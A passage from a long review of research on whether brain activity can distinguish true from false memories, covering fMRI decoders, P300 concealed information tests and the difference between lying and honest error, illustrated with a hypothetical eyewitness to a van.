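True and false memories both raised activity in an area of only 27 cubic millimetres, the volume of a cube with three-millimetre sides. Several other parts of the lateral occipital complex still responded more to true memories. The researchers also had to pool vivid memories with vaguer ones to get enough trials, so some of the false memories may have been little more than hunches.

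In an earlier experiment, Karanian and Slotnick asked participants whether shapes had been moving or still. True memories of motion activated the brain's motion area, while false ones activated language regions instead. Karanian and Slotnick explain the contrast by proposing that the lateral occipital complex contributes to the conscious experience of shape, whereas the motion area works largely outside consciousness. A false memory is a conscious experience, so on this view it should involve only areas that contribute to conscious experience.

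On this account, false memories should not usually activate the primary visual cortex (V1, or BA17). Three earlier studies had reported false-memory activity there, but Karanian and Slotnick attributed it to priming in two of them and to mental imagery in the third. They thought memory for location might be an exception, because other work had linked V1 to conscious memory of where things were. In 2018 they reported that when participants were sure or very sure which side a shape had been on, but were wrong, early visual areas on both sides of the brain were active, including V1.

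They followed up by giving participants eight minutes of magnetic stimulation between study and test, over left V1, right V1 or, as a control, the top of the head. Stimulating V1 led to fewer confident false memories than stimulating the control site. This suggests that V1 helps produce these errors, and it is stronger evidence for that than brain activity that merely accompanies them.

More recent studies also support this view. Fandakova and Dennis (2024), in *Introduction to the special issue*, describe one in which true and false memories of location activated overlapping regions, including V1, with more overlap in men than in women. In another, participants studied scenes such as a bathroom. The objects they had seen produced patterns of brain activity similar to those for unseen objects that would fit the same scene, even in early visual areas. Fandakova and Dennis treat the role of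 the visual areas in false memory as an open question.

### What recurs across many studies

A region whose activity did not distinguish true from false memories in one experiment might still do so across many. According to *Disentangling False Memories*, Kurkela and Dennis combined the results of 28 event-related fMRI studies in 2016. They tested whether the locations of peak activity reported in the studies clustered more tightly than expected by chance.

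Fandakova and Dennis report that the medial superior frontal gyrus, left precentral gyrus and left inferior parietal cortex were repeatedly active when people retrieved false memories. They link this activity to retrieving events and to controlling and checking what comes to mind. Someone who struggles before remembering correctly presumably needs the same processes, so activity in these regions would be a poor sign that a memory is false.

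The meta-analysis found no part of the medial temporal lobe that was consistently active when people formed or retrieved false memories. This is surprising, since the medial temporal lobe includes the hippocampus and many single studies had reported activity there. The region may still play a part, and the inconsistency may reflect differences between people. Jeye, Karanian and Slotnick (2017), in *The Anterior Prefrontal Cortex and the Hippocampus Are Negatively Correlated*, found that participants with more hippocampal activity during false memories of location had less activity in the anterior prefrontal cortex. If some people rely on one region and some on the other, a group average could show activity in either region or in neither.

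The kind of error may matter as well. In 2023 Herz and colleagues published recordings of hippocampal activity from the moments before people recalled items correctly or falsely. The activity predicted when people would assign an item to the wrong context. Such an error concerns when or where something happened, so the person may still be recalling something real from a different occasion. Fandakova and Dennis cite the study as an example of a medial temporal contribution that depends on the situation.

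### Familiar lures and false recollections

Some of the disagreement about the hippocampus may arise because researchers have given different experiences the same label. A person may accept a lure because it feels vaguely familiar, or because she falsely recollects hearing it in a particular voice. In *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim (2026) try to measure these two experiences separately.

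Their model includes false familiarity, in which a lure simply feels old enough to accept, and false recollection, in which the person retrieves details that wrongly tie the lure to the study phase. It also includes recollection rejection, in which the person remembers the studied item well enough to see that the lure is different ("I saw *frog*, not *frogs*"). The chance of answering "old" to a lure is then

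P("old" | lure) = *f* + (1 − *f* − *r*) × Φ(*d*/2 − *c*),

and the chance of answering "old" to an unrelated new item is

P("old" | new) = Φ(−*d*/2 − *c*).

Here *f* is the probability of false recollection and *r* is the probability of recollection rejection. *d* is the average difference in familiarity between lures and new items, in standard deviations, and *c* is how much familiarity the person requires before answering "old". Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

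Researchers can estimate these quantities from confidence ratings. Under the model's assumptions, false recollection leads to "sure old" answers and recollection rejection to "sure new" ones, while familiarity spreads answers across the whole scale. Parks and colleagues fitted the model to 20 sets of ratings from 11 published studies. False familiarity accounted for many errors on lures, though most studies also showed some false recollection.

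In one of those studies, Kim and Cabeza scanned people during a word-list test and found that confident true recognition produced more hippocampal activity than confident false recognition, whereas confident false recognition produced more activity in frontal and parietal regions. When Parks and colleagues analysed the confidence ratings from that experiment, they estimated false recollection at effectively zero, with *r* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.53. With these values and *c* = 0.5, chosen for illustration, the equations give acceptance rates of about 37% for lures and 22% for new words without any false recollection. The scans may therefore have compared true recollection with false familiarity, in which case the hippocampal difference reflects recollection more than it reflects whether the memory was true.

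Parks and colleagues predict from this that where false recollection is common, the hippocampus should be active in both confident true and confident false recognition. Their estimates of false recollection were higher for lures strongly related to the studied list and in older adults, which suggests testing the prediction in those cases. If it holds, hippocampal activity would not distinguish true memories from the false ones that people report with the most confidence and detail.

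The model still needs a stricter test. Parks and colleagues fitted it to group data and call the result a proof of concept. A six-point confidence scale gives only five points on each curve, so a flexible model should fit well even if it is partly wrong. Parks and colleagues also list misinformation among the areas where the model is untested, so we don't know whether it applies to the second witness.

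### Differences that survive

Defenders of sensory reactivation can accept much of this evidence. Their hypothesis is about what the senses took in, so it should hold when true and false items differ in sensory history and the test reactivates that history. On this reading, V1 activity for a shape remembered in the wrong place is a weak counterexample, because the participant did see the shape.

Zhu and colleagues tested how much sensory history matters by varying whether people heard or read words at study and at test. In a behavioural experiment with 118 students, those who heard the lists and then read the test words accepted 59% of the lures. Those who read both times, heard both times, or read the lists and then heard the test words accepted 42% to 44%. Another 59 students then did the task in a scanner. All read the test words, but about half had read the lists and half had heard them.

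For each test word, the researchers measured how closely its activity pattern matched the patterns of all 72 studied words. In the left middle frontal gyrus, a closer match went with "old" answers to both studied words and lures, whether students had read or heard the lists, so the match followed what they believed. In the visual cortex, among students who had read the lists, the match was closer for studied words they recognised than for unrelated words they rejected, but no closer for lures they accepted than for lures they rejected. Neither comparison showed a reliable difference among students who had heard the lists.

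This result could explain some earlier disagreements. Zhu and colleagues point out that early studies in which participants read words at both stages found more visual activity for true memories, while studies in which they heard the words first did not. The evidence is still somewhat indirect, because it comes from comparing recognised words with rejected unrelated ones rather than true memories with false ones.

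Laboratory participants often see each item several times, which raises the question of whether a single glance leaves a trace strong enough to be reactivated. *Early Visual Cortex Supports One-Shot Episodic Memory via Spatially Tuned Reactivation* reports a study of 19 people who saw each object once, away from the centre of their vision. When they later recognised or recalled the objects, activity in early visual cortex reflected where each object had been. During recognition, this happened even though nobody had asked them about location. The result supports reactivation after one encounter, but the study compared remembered objects with forgotten ones, so it doesn't show whether false memories would produce different activity.

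Shao and colleagues report differences of another kind in their 2026 study. They made two versions of each event, in which, for example, a man hid behind either a lamp post or a tree trunk, and compared activity patterns between people. If the patterns are more similar in two people who saw the same version than in two who saw different versions, they must reflect the detail and not just the scene. The study had 100 participants, but the results on true and false recall come from 43 of them, who described the events aloud in the scanner both before and after reading misinformation.

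Pairs who shared a true memory had similar patterns for the detail in the right angular gyrus while they viewed the event, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and left middle temporal gyrus during the final recall. Pairs who shared a false memory had similar patterns in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex while they read the misinformation, but in no region during the final recall. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex helps people work out what others are thinking. Shao and colleagues suggest that the participants, who believed that other witnesses had written the accounts, were judging whether to trust them.

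The difference at final recall should be interpreted cautiously. There were 3,492 same-version pairs for shared true memories and only 313 for shared false ones, so the analysis was much less likely to detect a pattern in the false memories. The difference could also come from practice, because true memories counted only if participants had recalled the detail both times, while false memories appeared only the second time. Consistent with this, the true memories had no detectable pattern for the detail during the first recall. Neither region found at final recall was a visual area, and earlier studies linked both to conceptual details, so the finding gives little support to a sensory marker.

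An experiment described by Fandakova and Dennis suggests that true and false recall are at least partly separable. Participants watched a film excerpt and then heard misinformation about it. Electrical stimulation of the left inferior parietal lobe during retrieval increased recall of true details but did not change how much misinformation they reported. This result is compatible with the reconstructive view if true memories draw on some ingredients more heavily than false ones do.

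### When to expect a sensory difference

The table shows what the experiments suggest for some common combinations. In every case, the person must also have stored the sensory detail, and the question or cue must bring it back.

| Source of the true memory | Source of the false memory | Sensory difference to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a detail | Hearing a false version of it | Yes: visual activity for the true memory, auditory activity for the false one |
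| Seeing a picture | Imagining the picture | Yes on average, though vivid imagining should shrink it |
| Reading a word, then a printed test | Meaning shared with the list | Probably, in visual cortex |
| Hearing a word, then a printed test | Meaning shared with the list | Little or none in visual cortex |
| Remembering where a shape was | Seeing the shape but misplacing it | Not reliably, since confident errors also involve V1 |
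| Seeing a detail | Seeing a false version, as in a doctored photograph | None that depends on which sense was involved |

The first row describes the second witness, so she is a fairly good candidate for a sensory marker. But the marker would indicate the source of her memory, and a memory from either source can be true or false. Suppose the van was white and only looked grey in poor light. Her memory of a white van would then be true, although she got the colour from the bystander, and auditory activity might still accompany it. Another witness who trusted his eyes would have a false memory of a grey van, accompanied by visual activity. An investigator who relied on the sensory trace would misjudge both memories.

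This doesn't happen in the laboratory, because the experimenter decides that the photographs are true and the later account is false. With a real accident, an investigator could at best learn from the scan that the witness was drawing on something she had seen, and would still have to find out whether she had seen it correctly.

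## The view that decoders read belief, and how accurate they are on one memory

Most of what researchers know about true and false memories in the brain comes from averages over many memories, but a police officer or a judge usually has only one to assess. Bernstein and Loftus (2009), in *How to Tell If a Particular Memory Is True or False*, distinguish between studying groups of memories, the person who reports them, and one particular memory. They knew of no measure of brain activity that could predict whether a single memory was true. Their example is a woman who testifies that her grandfather abused her, based on a memory she recovered in therapy. A court couldn't tell whether her memory is real from the sensory detail in her account, because real memories contain more such detail only on average, and suggestion and imagination can add it too.

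Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010), in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, used decoders to classify memories one at a time. Their results suggest that a decoder can detect fairly well whether a person believes they have encountered something before, but can barely detect whether they really have.

### Four hundred faces

Sixteen young adults tried to memorise 210 photographs of faces, looking at each for four seconds. About an hour later, they saw 400 faces in the scanner, half of them studied and half new. Each face appeared for two seconds, followed by an eight-second pause. Participants chose one of five answers: they recollected something about first seeing the face, were confident they had studied it, thought they had studied it but were unsure, thought it was new but were unsure, or were confident it was new. They were right about 71% of the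 faces.

For each face, the researchers reduced the scan to a single pattern of activity across about 23,000 voxels, taken four to eight seconds after the face appeared, when the blood response is near its peak. They left out the regions that control movement so the decoder couldn't detect which button the participant pressed. They trained the decoder on nine tenths of a participant's trials and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this until every trial had served as a test.

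The first decoder separated hits from correct rejections with an average AUC of 0.83, ranging from 0.76 to 0.93 across participants. Its accuracy was 76% when it classified every trial, and rose to as much as 95% on the trials where its output was strongest. Rissman and Murphy (2024), in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, describe the 0.83 as an accuracy of 83%, but the 2010 paper reports it as the AUC and gives the accuracy as 76%.

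These high accuracy figures don't show whether the decoder was detecting people's beliefs about a face or whether they had actually seen it. In hits and correct rejections the two match, so the decoder could have relied on either. Participants were wrong about 29% of the faces, so a decoder that identified their beliefs perfectly would still have been wrong about whether they had seen the face 29% of the time.

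### Separating belief from history

Rissman and colleagues separated belief from history by comparing items with the same history, and found that the decoder could still detect belief. Among old items, it distinguished hits from misses with an AUC of 0.75, and among new items, it distinguished false alarms from correct rejections with an AUC of 0.70.

Holding belief constant was harder, because participants made few confident errors. The average participant claimed to recollect 2.3 new faces, and confidently called 11.2 other new faces old and 11.4 studied faces new. The researchers needed at least 18 trials of each kind to train a decoder, so they used only the answers that participants were unsure about. The decoder separated studied faces from new ones with an AUC of 0.59 among the faces that participants hesitantly called old. The AUC was 0.51, no better than chance, among the faces they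 hesitantly called new.

The table lists these results and three others discussed below. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the accuracy on a single face that each AUC implies, assuming bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, equal numbers of the two kinds of face, and the best possible cut-off.

| Comparison | What differs | Participants | AUC | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
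| Hits and correct rejections | History and belief | 16 | 0.83 | 75% |
| Hits and misses | Belief | 15 | 0.75 | 68% |
| False alarms and correct rejections | Belief | 16 | 0.70 | 64% |
| Unsure hits and unsure misses | Belief | 12 | 0.67 | 62% |
| Unsure false alarms and unsure correct rejections | Belief | 15 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Unsure hits and unsure false alarms | History | 13 | 0.59 | 56% |
| Unsure misses and unsure correct rejections | History | 14 | 0.51 | 51% |
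| Studied and new faces, with no question about memory | History | 7 | 0.56 | 54% |

The 0.75 and 0.70 include confident answers, so comparing them with the 0.59 and 0.51 would be unfair. When the researchers also limited the belief comparisons to unsure answers, the AUCs fell to 0.67 and 0.66. Belief was still easier to decode than history, but only by about 0.08 for faces that participants called old.

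The AUC of 0.59 might reflect a real sensory trace. Rissman and colleagues also ran the decoder on one small cluster of voxels at a time. It separated true from false recognition best in two places, one of which was an area on the underside of the right temporal lobe that helps process faces. Average activity there did not differ detectably between true and false recognition, so any information must have been in the fine pattern of activity. This would fit the sensory reactivation hypothesis, although the AUC in that area was only 0.57.

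The decoder may still have been picking up belief. An "unsure, but old" answer can mean anything from a strong hunch to a pure guess, and studied faces probably felt slightly more familiar than new ones even when people gave this answer. Rissman and colleagues raise this possibility because a decoder that could detect whether a face had been studied should also have had some success with faces people called new. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since the studied faces that people fail to recognise probably left the weakest traces.

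The second witness is sure that the van was white, whereas the false alarms in this experiment were hesitant answers about unfamiliar faces, and some were presumably guesses. The researchers had not designed the new faces to provoke false memories. The result therefore doesn't show whether confident false memories would be easier or harder to detect.

### When nobody asks about memory

In a second experiment, seven new participants rated the attractiveness of the faces without knowing that a memory test would follow. During the first half of the scan, they only had to say whether each face was male or female. In the second half, they answered the same memory questions as the first group.

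When participants answered memory questions, a decoder separated studied from new faces with an AUC of 0.71 across both right and wrong answers. When they judged the sex of the faces, the AUC fell to 0.56, which was not significantly different from chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. A decoder trained on one half of the scan and tested on the other also performed at chance.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to detect memories that a person cannot report. As Slotnick and Schacter's experiments with shapes suggested, an earlier encounter can change how the brain processes something even when the person doesn't recognise it. Rissman and colleagues found such a change while participants judged the sex of faces. On average, studied faces produced less activity than new ones in several visual and medial temporal regions. But the effect was apparently too weak and variable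 for a decoder to use on single trials. With only seven participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to decode whether a face had been studied.

The result also suggests that "reading belief" is a loose description of what these decoders do. If a familiar face always produced the same recognition signal, the decoder should have found it during the male/female task too. The signal seems to depend on the person trying to decide whether they remember something. Rissman and Murphy accept that the decoder may partly be detecting the process of making that decision.

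Much of the signal is also coarse. When Rissman and colleagues replaced the 23,000 voxels with the average activity in 80 large regions, the AUC for telling hits from correct rejections fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. These averages probably reflect general processes, such as searching memory or weighing evidence, more than the content of a particular memory.

Different people's brains seem to carry out these processes in similar ways. Decoders trained entirely on other participants generally worked about as well as those trained on the participant's own data, so an investigator might not need to train a new decoder for each witness. The exception was telling true from false recognition. Decoders trained on the participant's own data could separate unsure hits from unsure false alarms, but those trained on other people did no better than chance. To train a decoder on a witness's own false memories,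 an investigator would need to know which of her memories were false. A word-list test could produce some known false memories, but a decoder trained on misremembered words might not work on a memory of a van.

### What an AUC of 0.59 means for one memory

Suppose a decoder with an AUC of 0.59 has to judge a single memory that is equally likely to be true or false. With the same bell curves as in the table, the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is

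*d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.59) ≈ 0.32,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The best cut-off is halfway between the two centres, and the chance of a correct verdict is

Φ(*d*/2) = Φ(0.16) ≈ 0.56.

The decoder would therefore be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For the AUC of 0.83, the same calculation gives 75% accuracy, close to the 76% that Rissman and colleagues measured, so the bell-curve assumption seems reasonable, at least for that comparison.

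The decoder's classification would be even less informative if most of the memories in question were true. If one memory in ten were false, a memory the decoder classified as false would have only about a 13% chance of being false, up from 10%. That increase is too small to justify a court changing its mind about a witness.

Averaging *n* independent trials would raise the chance of a correct verdict to Φ(*d*√*n*/2). To reach 95%, *d*√*n*/2 has to be about 1.645, which requires about 105 trials. Each trial in Rissman and colleagues' procedure took ten seconds, so 105 trials would take less than 18 minutes, a manageable time in the scanner. But the formula doesn't apply to 105 questions about one van, because those trials would not be independent.

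Some of the noise in each measurement comes from the scanner or from wandering attention and changes from moment to moment, so repetition averages it out. But some comes from the memory itself. For example, a false memory may be unusually vivid and produce activity typical of a true memory every time the person recalls it. Averaging over a hundred different faces largely cancels out such peculiarities, but they remain after a hundred questions about the same van.

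If the errors in any two measurements have a correlation of ρ, then *n* measurements are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many questions the investigator asks. Take a correlation of 0.1, chosen for illustration. In that case, 105 questions are worth about nine independent trials, and the accuracy is about 69%. Further questions would add almost nothing. To reach 95% at all, the correlation would have to be below about 0.01.

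*Evidence of memory from brain data* warns that repeated testing can also strengthen a fading memory or make the person more confident in it.

Bernstein and Loftus hope researchers will eventually combine brain measures with other evidence about the person and the memory. They mention questionnaires that measure suggestibility, although these have given mixed results. Criteria-based content analysis scores an account on 19 features, such as unusual details and spontaneous corrections. In a review of 37 studies, the amount of detail best separated true from false statements of these features, but the differences in controlled experiments were fairly small.

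Combining weak measures improves accuracy slowly. If several measures have independent errors, their combined separation is the square root of the sum of their squared separations. Four measures, each as good as the decoder, would give a separation of 0.64 and an accuracy of about 63%. Traffic camera footage of the van would be far more useful than any of them. Bernstein and Loftus concede that it may be virtually impossible to judge a particular memory reliably without independent corroboration.

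### Memories from daily life

Seeing a face for four seconds in a laboratory leaves a much less detailed memory than spending an afternoon with friends. Real-life experiences include places, people, movement and purpose, so memories of them might contain more information that a decoder can detect.

Rissman and another group of colleagues tested this in 2016. For three weeks, participants wore cameras around their necks that photographed their daily lives. According to *Differential Medial Temporal Lobe and Parietal Cortical Contributions* (2018), which describes the procedure, they were all Stanford undergraduates living on campus, which gave the researchers some control over the kinds of events they experienced. About a week after returning the cameras, participants viewed sequences of four photographs in a scanner. Each sequence showed one event of up to five minutes, from either their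 own life or another participant's. They had to say whose life it was and how well they remembered the event.

Rissman and Murphy report that the decoder separated participants' own events from other people's with an average accuracy of 91%, and at least 80% for every participant. It performed just as well on events from the first week of camera wearing as on events from the last. It also separated events that participants recalled in detail from events that only seemed familiar, with 72% accuracy.

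But the 91%, like the AUC of 0.83 for faces, comes only from trials that participants got right. They answered about 80% of the questions correctly, and the rest of their answers were either errors or "unsure" responses. That left too few false memories to test whether the decoder could detect them, so the experiment does not show that richer memories make history easier to decode.

Another result suggests that the decoder was again using general signs of recognition. The decoder from the face experiment predicted participants' judgements in the camera experiment more than two thirds of the time, and the decoder from the camera experiment did about as well on the face data. Since the face decoder was trained on responses to photographs of strangers, it could not have learned anything about these students' lives and must have learned something about how people's brains respond when they judge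 that they remember.

Other studies of real memories also have difficulty separating truth from belief. In *Eight Weddings and Six Funerals* (2018), fourteen women read sentences about emotional events and judged whether each event had really happened to them. Patterns in several brain areas, including early visual cortex, distinguished true sentences from false ones. The researchers concluded that the brain's network for personal memories monitors whether those memories are true. But people are rarely wrong about which weddings and funerals they attended, so the patterns may have reflected what the women believed. A stronger test would need events that the women sincerely but wrongly remembered.

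A 2018 study by Chow and colleagues comes closer to the problem of the two witnesses because it separated living through an event from seeing pictures of it. Participants again wore cameras, and the day before the scan they looked at some of the photographs from their own life and some from another person's. Rissman and Murphy report that patterns in one set of brain regions, including the medial temporal lobe and the medial prefrontal cortex, better indicated whether the event was the participant's own. Patterns in another set, mostly in the left frontal and parietal lobes, better indicated whether the participant had seen the photographs the day before.

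First-hand experience and second-hand knowledge therefore seem to leave partly different traces, which might help in detecting where a memory came from. However, the study was not designed to make participants mistake another person's experience for their own. The second witness has made that kind of mistake, and it isn't clear that her brain activity would show the difference.

### Knowledge without experience

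The concealed information test is a common method for finding out whether a suspect knows something that only the culprit should know. It measures recognition rather than deception, which is a problem because people can recognise the details of an event without having been there.

Suppose the police want to know whether a suspect recognises a stolen ring. They show the suspect words or pictures on a screen, with the ring appearing occasionally among many pieces of jewellery unrelated to the crime. The suspect presses a separate button for one other item, which shows how their brain responds to something they certainly recognise. Electrodes on the scalp record the P300, a positive voltage that appears about 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after something rare and meaningful. If the ring produces a larger P300 than the unrelated jewellery, the suspect probably knows that it matters.

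P300 tests can work well on individuals. Meixner and Rosenfeld asked participants to wear a small video camera for four hours. The next day, they showed some of them words related to their activities, such as "grocery store", mixed with irrelevant ones, such as "movie theater". Other participants saw only irrelevant words. The P300 correctly separated all 12 people who had seen words about their own activities from the 12 who had not. But the researchers were judging whether a person recognised a set of facts rather than a single memory, and getting a reliable P300 typically takes several hundred presentations. In a study that Rissman and Murphy cite, classifications of memories from single EEG trials were correct only 56% to 61% of the time.

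A more basic problem is that innocent people may also know about the crime, and the P300 doesn't show why a detail is meaningful to someone. In an experiment by Winograd and Rosenfeld, some participants were told to steal a "ring" but never carried out the theft. The word "ring" was meaningful to them too, and their responses were essentially indistinguishable from those of participants who had stolen it.

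In 2015, Peth and colleagues tested an fMRI decoder, which can use activity from the whole brain, on a mock theft of money and a compact disc. One group planned and carried out the theft, another planned it but never did it, and a third learned half of the relevant details in a neutral context. The decoder reliably detected whether a person knew details of the crime, but it identified the person's group no better than chance.

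The informed innocents presumably knew that they had not stolen the disc, so they were not misremembering anything. The result is still relevant to false memories because suggestion also gives people knowledge of things they never experienced. The second witness would probably recognise the phrase "white van" in a concealed information test. That would show that the phrase meant something to her, but it would also mean something to the bystander and to any detective who had read her statement.

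A guilty person can also try to avoid detection by changing what they think about, which can reduce an fMRI decoder's accuracy to chance. Someone making a sincere error has no reason to do this, but even with her full cooperation, the test can only detect what she recognises.

### Electrical responses to false recollections

Word lists are a more direct test of whether electrical responses distinguish true recognition from false. A concealed information test assumes that innocent people won't recognise the important items, but lures break this assumption because people can falsely recognise them.

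In *False Memory* (2001), Miller, Baratta and colleagues applied this idea to the P300. In two experiments, they compared its size and scalp distribution for studied words and falsely recognised lures. In *Limitations to the detection of deception* (2009), Allen and Mertens examined whether such memory errors limit tests of guilty knowledge. They ran two further word-list studies, designed to give any difference in brain activity the best chance of appearing, but the procedure still distinguished poorly between true and false recollections.

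The format of the test also affects the result. *The Similarity of Brain Activity Associated with True and False Recognition Memory* (1997) describes an experiment that presented the same kinds of words in two ways. When studied words and lures appeared in separate blocks, the electrical responses to them differed, especially at the front and left rear of the head. When the words were mixed, the responses were more similar. The researchers suggest that the format changes how people approach the task. A difference that depends on presenting many lures in a row would be of little use with a single disputed memory.

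The evidence is mixed, but it does show some differences between true and false recognition. *Late frontal brain potentials distinguish true and false recognition* (Goldmann, Sullivan and colleagues, 2003) used colour photographs grouped into categories. An earlier response over the parietal lobe was strongest for both true and false recognition, so it mostly followed whether the person accepted the picture as old. A later response over the frontal lobe was more positive for false recognition than for true recognition, which seems to be the kind of marker an investigator would want.

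However, the late response was also more positive when people correctly rejected a lure and when they failed to recognise a picture they had studied. These cases may all have involved difficult decisions. If so, the frontal response would indicate uncertainty or extra checking. A test based on it would wrongly cast doubt on a witness who had to think hard before answering correctly, and might miss one who was confidently wrong.

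Recordings from inside the brain avoid the blurring caused by the skull. Bernstein and Loftus describe a study in which epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, studied lists of words and then tried to recall them. Of five frequency ranges, fast gamma waves best distinguished correct from incorrect recall, and the researchers thought this might reflect the recollection of context. The result suggests that scalp recordings may miss some of the relevant activity, though implanting electrodes isn't an option for ordinary witnesses.

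### Whether better technology would help

In *Evidence of memory from brain data*, Murphy and Rissman ask whether the limits of memory detection are technological or biological. Better scanners, more data or better analysis would overcome a technological limit. A biological limit would remain even with perfect instruments, because the brain would not contain the information the investigator needs. They point out that a technological limit can look biological until the technology improves.

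The main argument for a biological limit is that the same method works well for detecting what a person believes happened but poorly for detecting what actually happened. Rissman and colleagues used the same scanner, participants and kind of decoder for both. If the reconstructive view is right, the finished memory may contain no record of which details the person filled in. Some details also never enter memory, because the person wasn't paying attention to them.

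Rissman and Murphy lean towards this explanation. They suggest that the nature of memory may matter more than the quality of the data or the analysis, and they expect the problem to persist. They argue that even a machine that displayed every detail coming to the witness's mind might not help much, because it would display her false memories too.

But success with a strong signal does not show that a weaker one is absent. The decoders for history also had fewer trials, averaging about 46 of each kind per participant, compared with 118 for hits and correct rejections. The researchers had also smoothed the images, which improved accuracy overall by several percentage points but could have blurred small differences between true and false memories. The face-processing area that seemed to separate the two appeared in an analysis of unsmoothed data.

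Group averages are another reason to think that part of the limit is technological. In both the candy-box and abstract-shape experiments, averaged brain activity showed traces of what people had seen that did not show in their answers. An average difference must come from differences in at least some individual trials, however faint, so the brain did contain relevant information. Better measurements might make more of it usable.

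The answer may therefore differ from one false memory to another. If the second witness never registered the colour of the van, or the bystander's account completely replaced it, no scanner could recover it. But if she stored both colours and now retrieves only white, there may still be a trace of grey that a better scanner could detect. A scan that found no trace could not distinguish these cases, because the trace might be missing or too faint to detect.

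To help settle the question, experiments could produce enough confident false memories to train a decoder, then increase the number of trials and the resolution of the scans. If accuracy for history kept rising while belief stayed constant, the present limit would be at least partly technological. If it levelled off near chance, a biological limit would become more plausible. Rissman and Murphy note that few fMRI studies have tried to classify true and false memories on individual trials, and that those that have typically found it much harder than classifying what people believed.

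## The view that lies and honest errors are different brain states

Suppose two witnesses tell the police that a grey van was white. The first remembers that it was grey and is lying, while the second misremembers it as white. Decoders detect what a person believes better than what actually happened, so it may be easier to tell a lie from an honest error than a true memory from a false one. A liar's statement conflicts with his belief, and several groups have looked for brain activity that accompanies this conflict. That activity should be absent when a person is sincerely wrong.

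### The extra work of lying

The polygraph, the traditional lie detector, records blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and sweating. All of these change with anxiety, so a frightened but honest person can fail and a calm liar can pass. Researchers who use brain scans hope to measure the mental work of lying more directly.

Several methods assume that the truth is the natural answer, so a liar has to inhibit it (Opancina, Sebek and Janjic, 2024, *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*). When a detective asks the first witness about the van, grey comes to mind. He has to remember not to say grey, stop himself from saying it, and choose another colour. A liar may also weigh the consequences, control his face and body, and try to work out whether the listener believes him (Toglia, Schmuller and colleagues, 2022, *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives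 on False Memory and Deception*). Psychologists call this mental work executive control, and much of it depends on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

Brain scans roughly fit this account. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a briefing for lawyers by Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues (2016), describes a 2014 meta-analysis of 23 fMRI studies. Several parts of the prefrontal cortex, the inferior parietal lobe and the anterior insula, an area folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, were more active when people lied than when they told the truth. But no region was more active in all or nearly all of the studies.

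Langleben, Dattilio and Gutheil (2006), in *True lies*, divide answering into two stages. A person first retrieves a memory and forms it into a coherent story, partly without being aware of it. The person then consciously decides whether to tell the story, hold it back or replace it, and a lie can occur only at this second stage.

The second witness's error comes from the first stage. When the detective asks about the van, white comes to mind and she says "white". A trace of the grey van may survive in her hippocampus, as the record of the blue candy box apparently did in the misinformation experiment, but she has nothing to suppress unless grey also occurs to her as a possible answer.

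If she wavers between the two colours, she has to weigh one against the other, which also takes executive control. The account therefore predicts that a confident error will look like telling the truth, at least in the second stage, but its prediction for a hesitant error is less clear.

### The same false answer, given for different reasons

To test the prediction, researchers can compare people who give the same false answer for different reasons. Abe, Okuda and colleagues (2008) did this with word lists and fMRI in *Neural Correlates of True Memory, False Memory, and Deception*. Participants heard lists of related words and later judged whether they knew the studied words, lures (related words they hadn't heard) and unrelated new words. The researchers told them to pretend not to know half of the studied words and to pretend to know half of the unrelated ones. They were not told to lie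 about lures, so when they claimed to know one, they were usually making a sincere error.

Abe and colleagues report three findings:

- Both kinds of pretending activated the prefrontal cortex, as the executive-control account predicts.
- True and false recognition differed in left temporoparietal regions that had probably helped to process the words when participants heard them. This supports the sensory reactivation hypothesis.
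- The left prefrontal cortex was more active when participants pretended to know a word than when they falsely recognised a lure or correctly rejected a new word. The right anterior hippocampus was more active during false recognition than during pretending or correct rejection.

The third finding is the important one for the two witnesses. Participants said they knew a word they had never heard both when they lied and when they were mistaken, but their brain activity differed between the two cases. One region was more active during lies, and another was more active during errors. If lying differed from being wrong only in being harder, there would be no obvious reason for any region to be more active during errors.

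However, participants lied about unrelated words but falsely recognized lures, so the kind of word differed as well as the sincerity of the answer. The hippocampal difference may therefore have come not from sincerity but from the meaning that lures share with studied words, as Cabeza and colleagues proposed for their own hippocampal result. The prefrontal difference is harder to explain this way, because pretending to know an unrelated word also produced more prefrontal activity than correctly rejecting one.

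### When participants lie about the lures themselves

Toglia and colleagues removed this problem by asking participants to lie about lures. The 33 students heard eight word lists and took an ordinary recognition test, in which most of them falsely recognised most of the lures. The researchers then explained the trick. Before each of eight further lists, they told participants which word would be missing and asked them to claim afterwards that they had heard it. Participants gave the false answer about 78% of the time.

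The researchers measured activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp and detects how much of it the blood absorbs. The method is cheap and portable, but it reaches only the outer part of the brain, so they couldn't use it to test the hippocampal finding.

Lies and false memories both produced more prefrontal activity than correct recognition of studied words, but they did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.81). The average difference between lies and false memories was about a twentieth of the difference between lies and correct recognition. The data therefore provide no evidence that lying requires more processing in the prefrontal cortex as a whole than being sincerely wrong.

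This is a problem for the view that a mistaken person has nothing to suppress. One explanation is that recognising a lure takes a different kind of effort. A participant who reads *sleep* after hearing *bed* and *pillow* may check her memory carefully before wrongly deciding that *sleep* was on the list. Participants also took about half a second longer to recognise a lure falsely than to lie about one. If careful checking and suppressing the truth both use the prefrontal cortex, a lie detector that relies on prefrontal activity could misclassify an honest person's uncertainty as deceit.

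The lies may also have been too easy. Participants knew before each list which word they would have to lie about, so they could prepare the answer and had little left to suppress. Toglia and colleagues suggest that lying about a word on instruction takes less thought than deceiving someone face to face. In a poker experiment they cite, players who chose to lie to an opponent had more prefrontal activity than players who lied on instruction.

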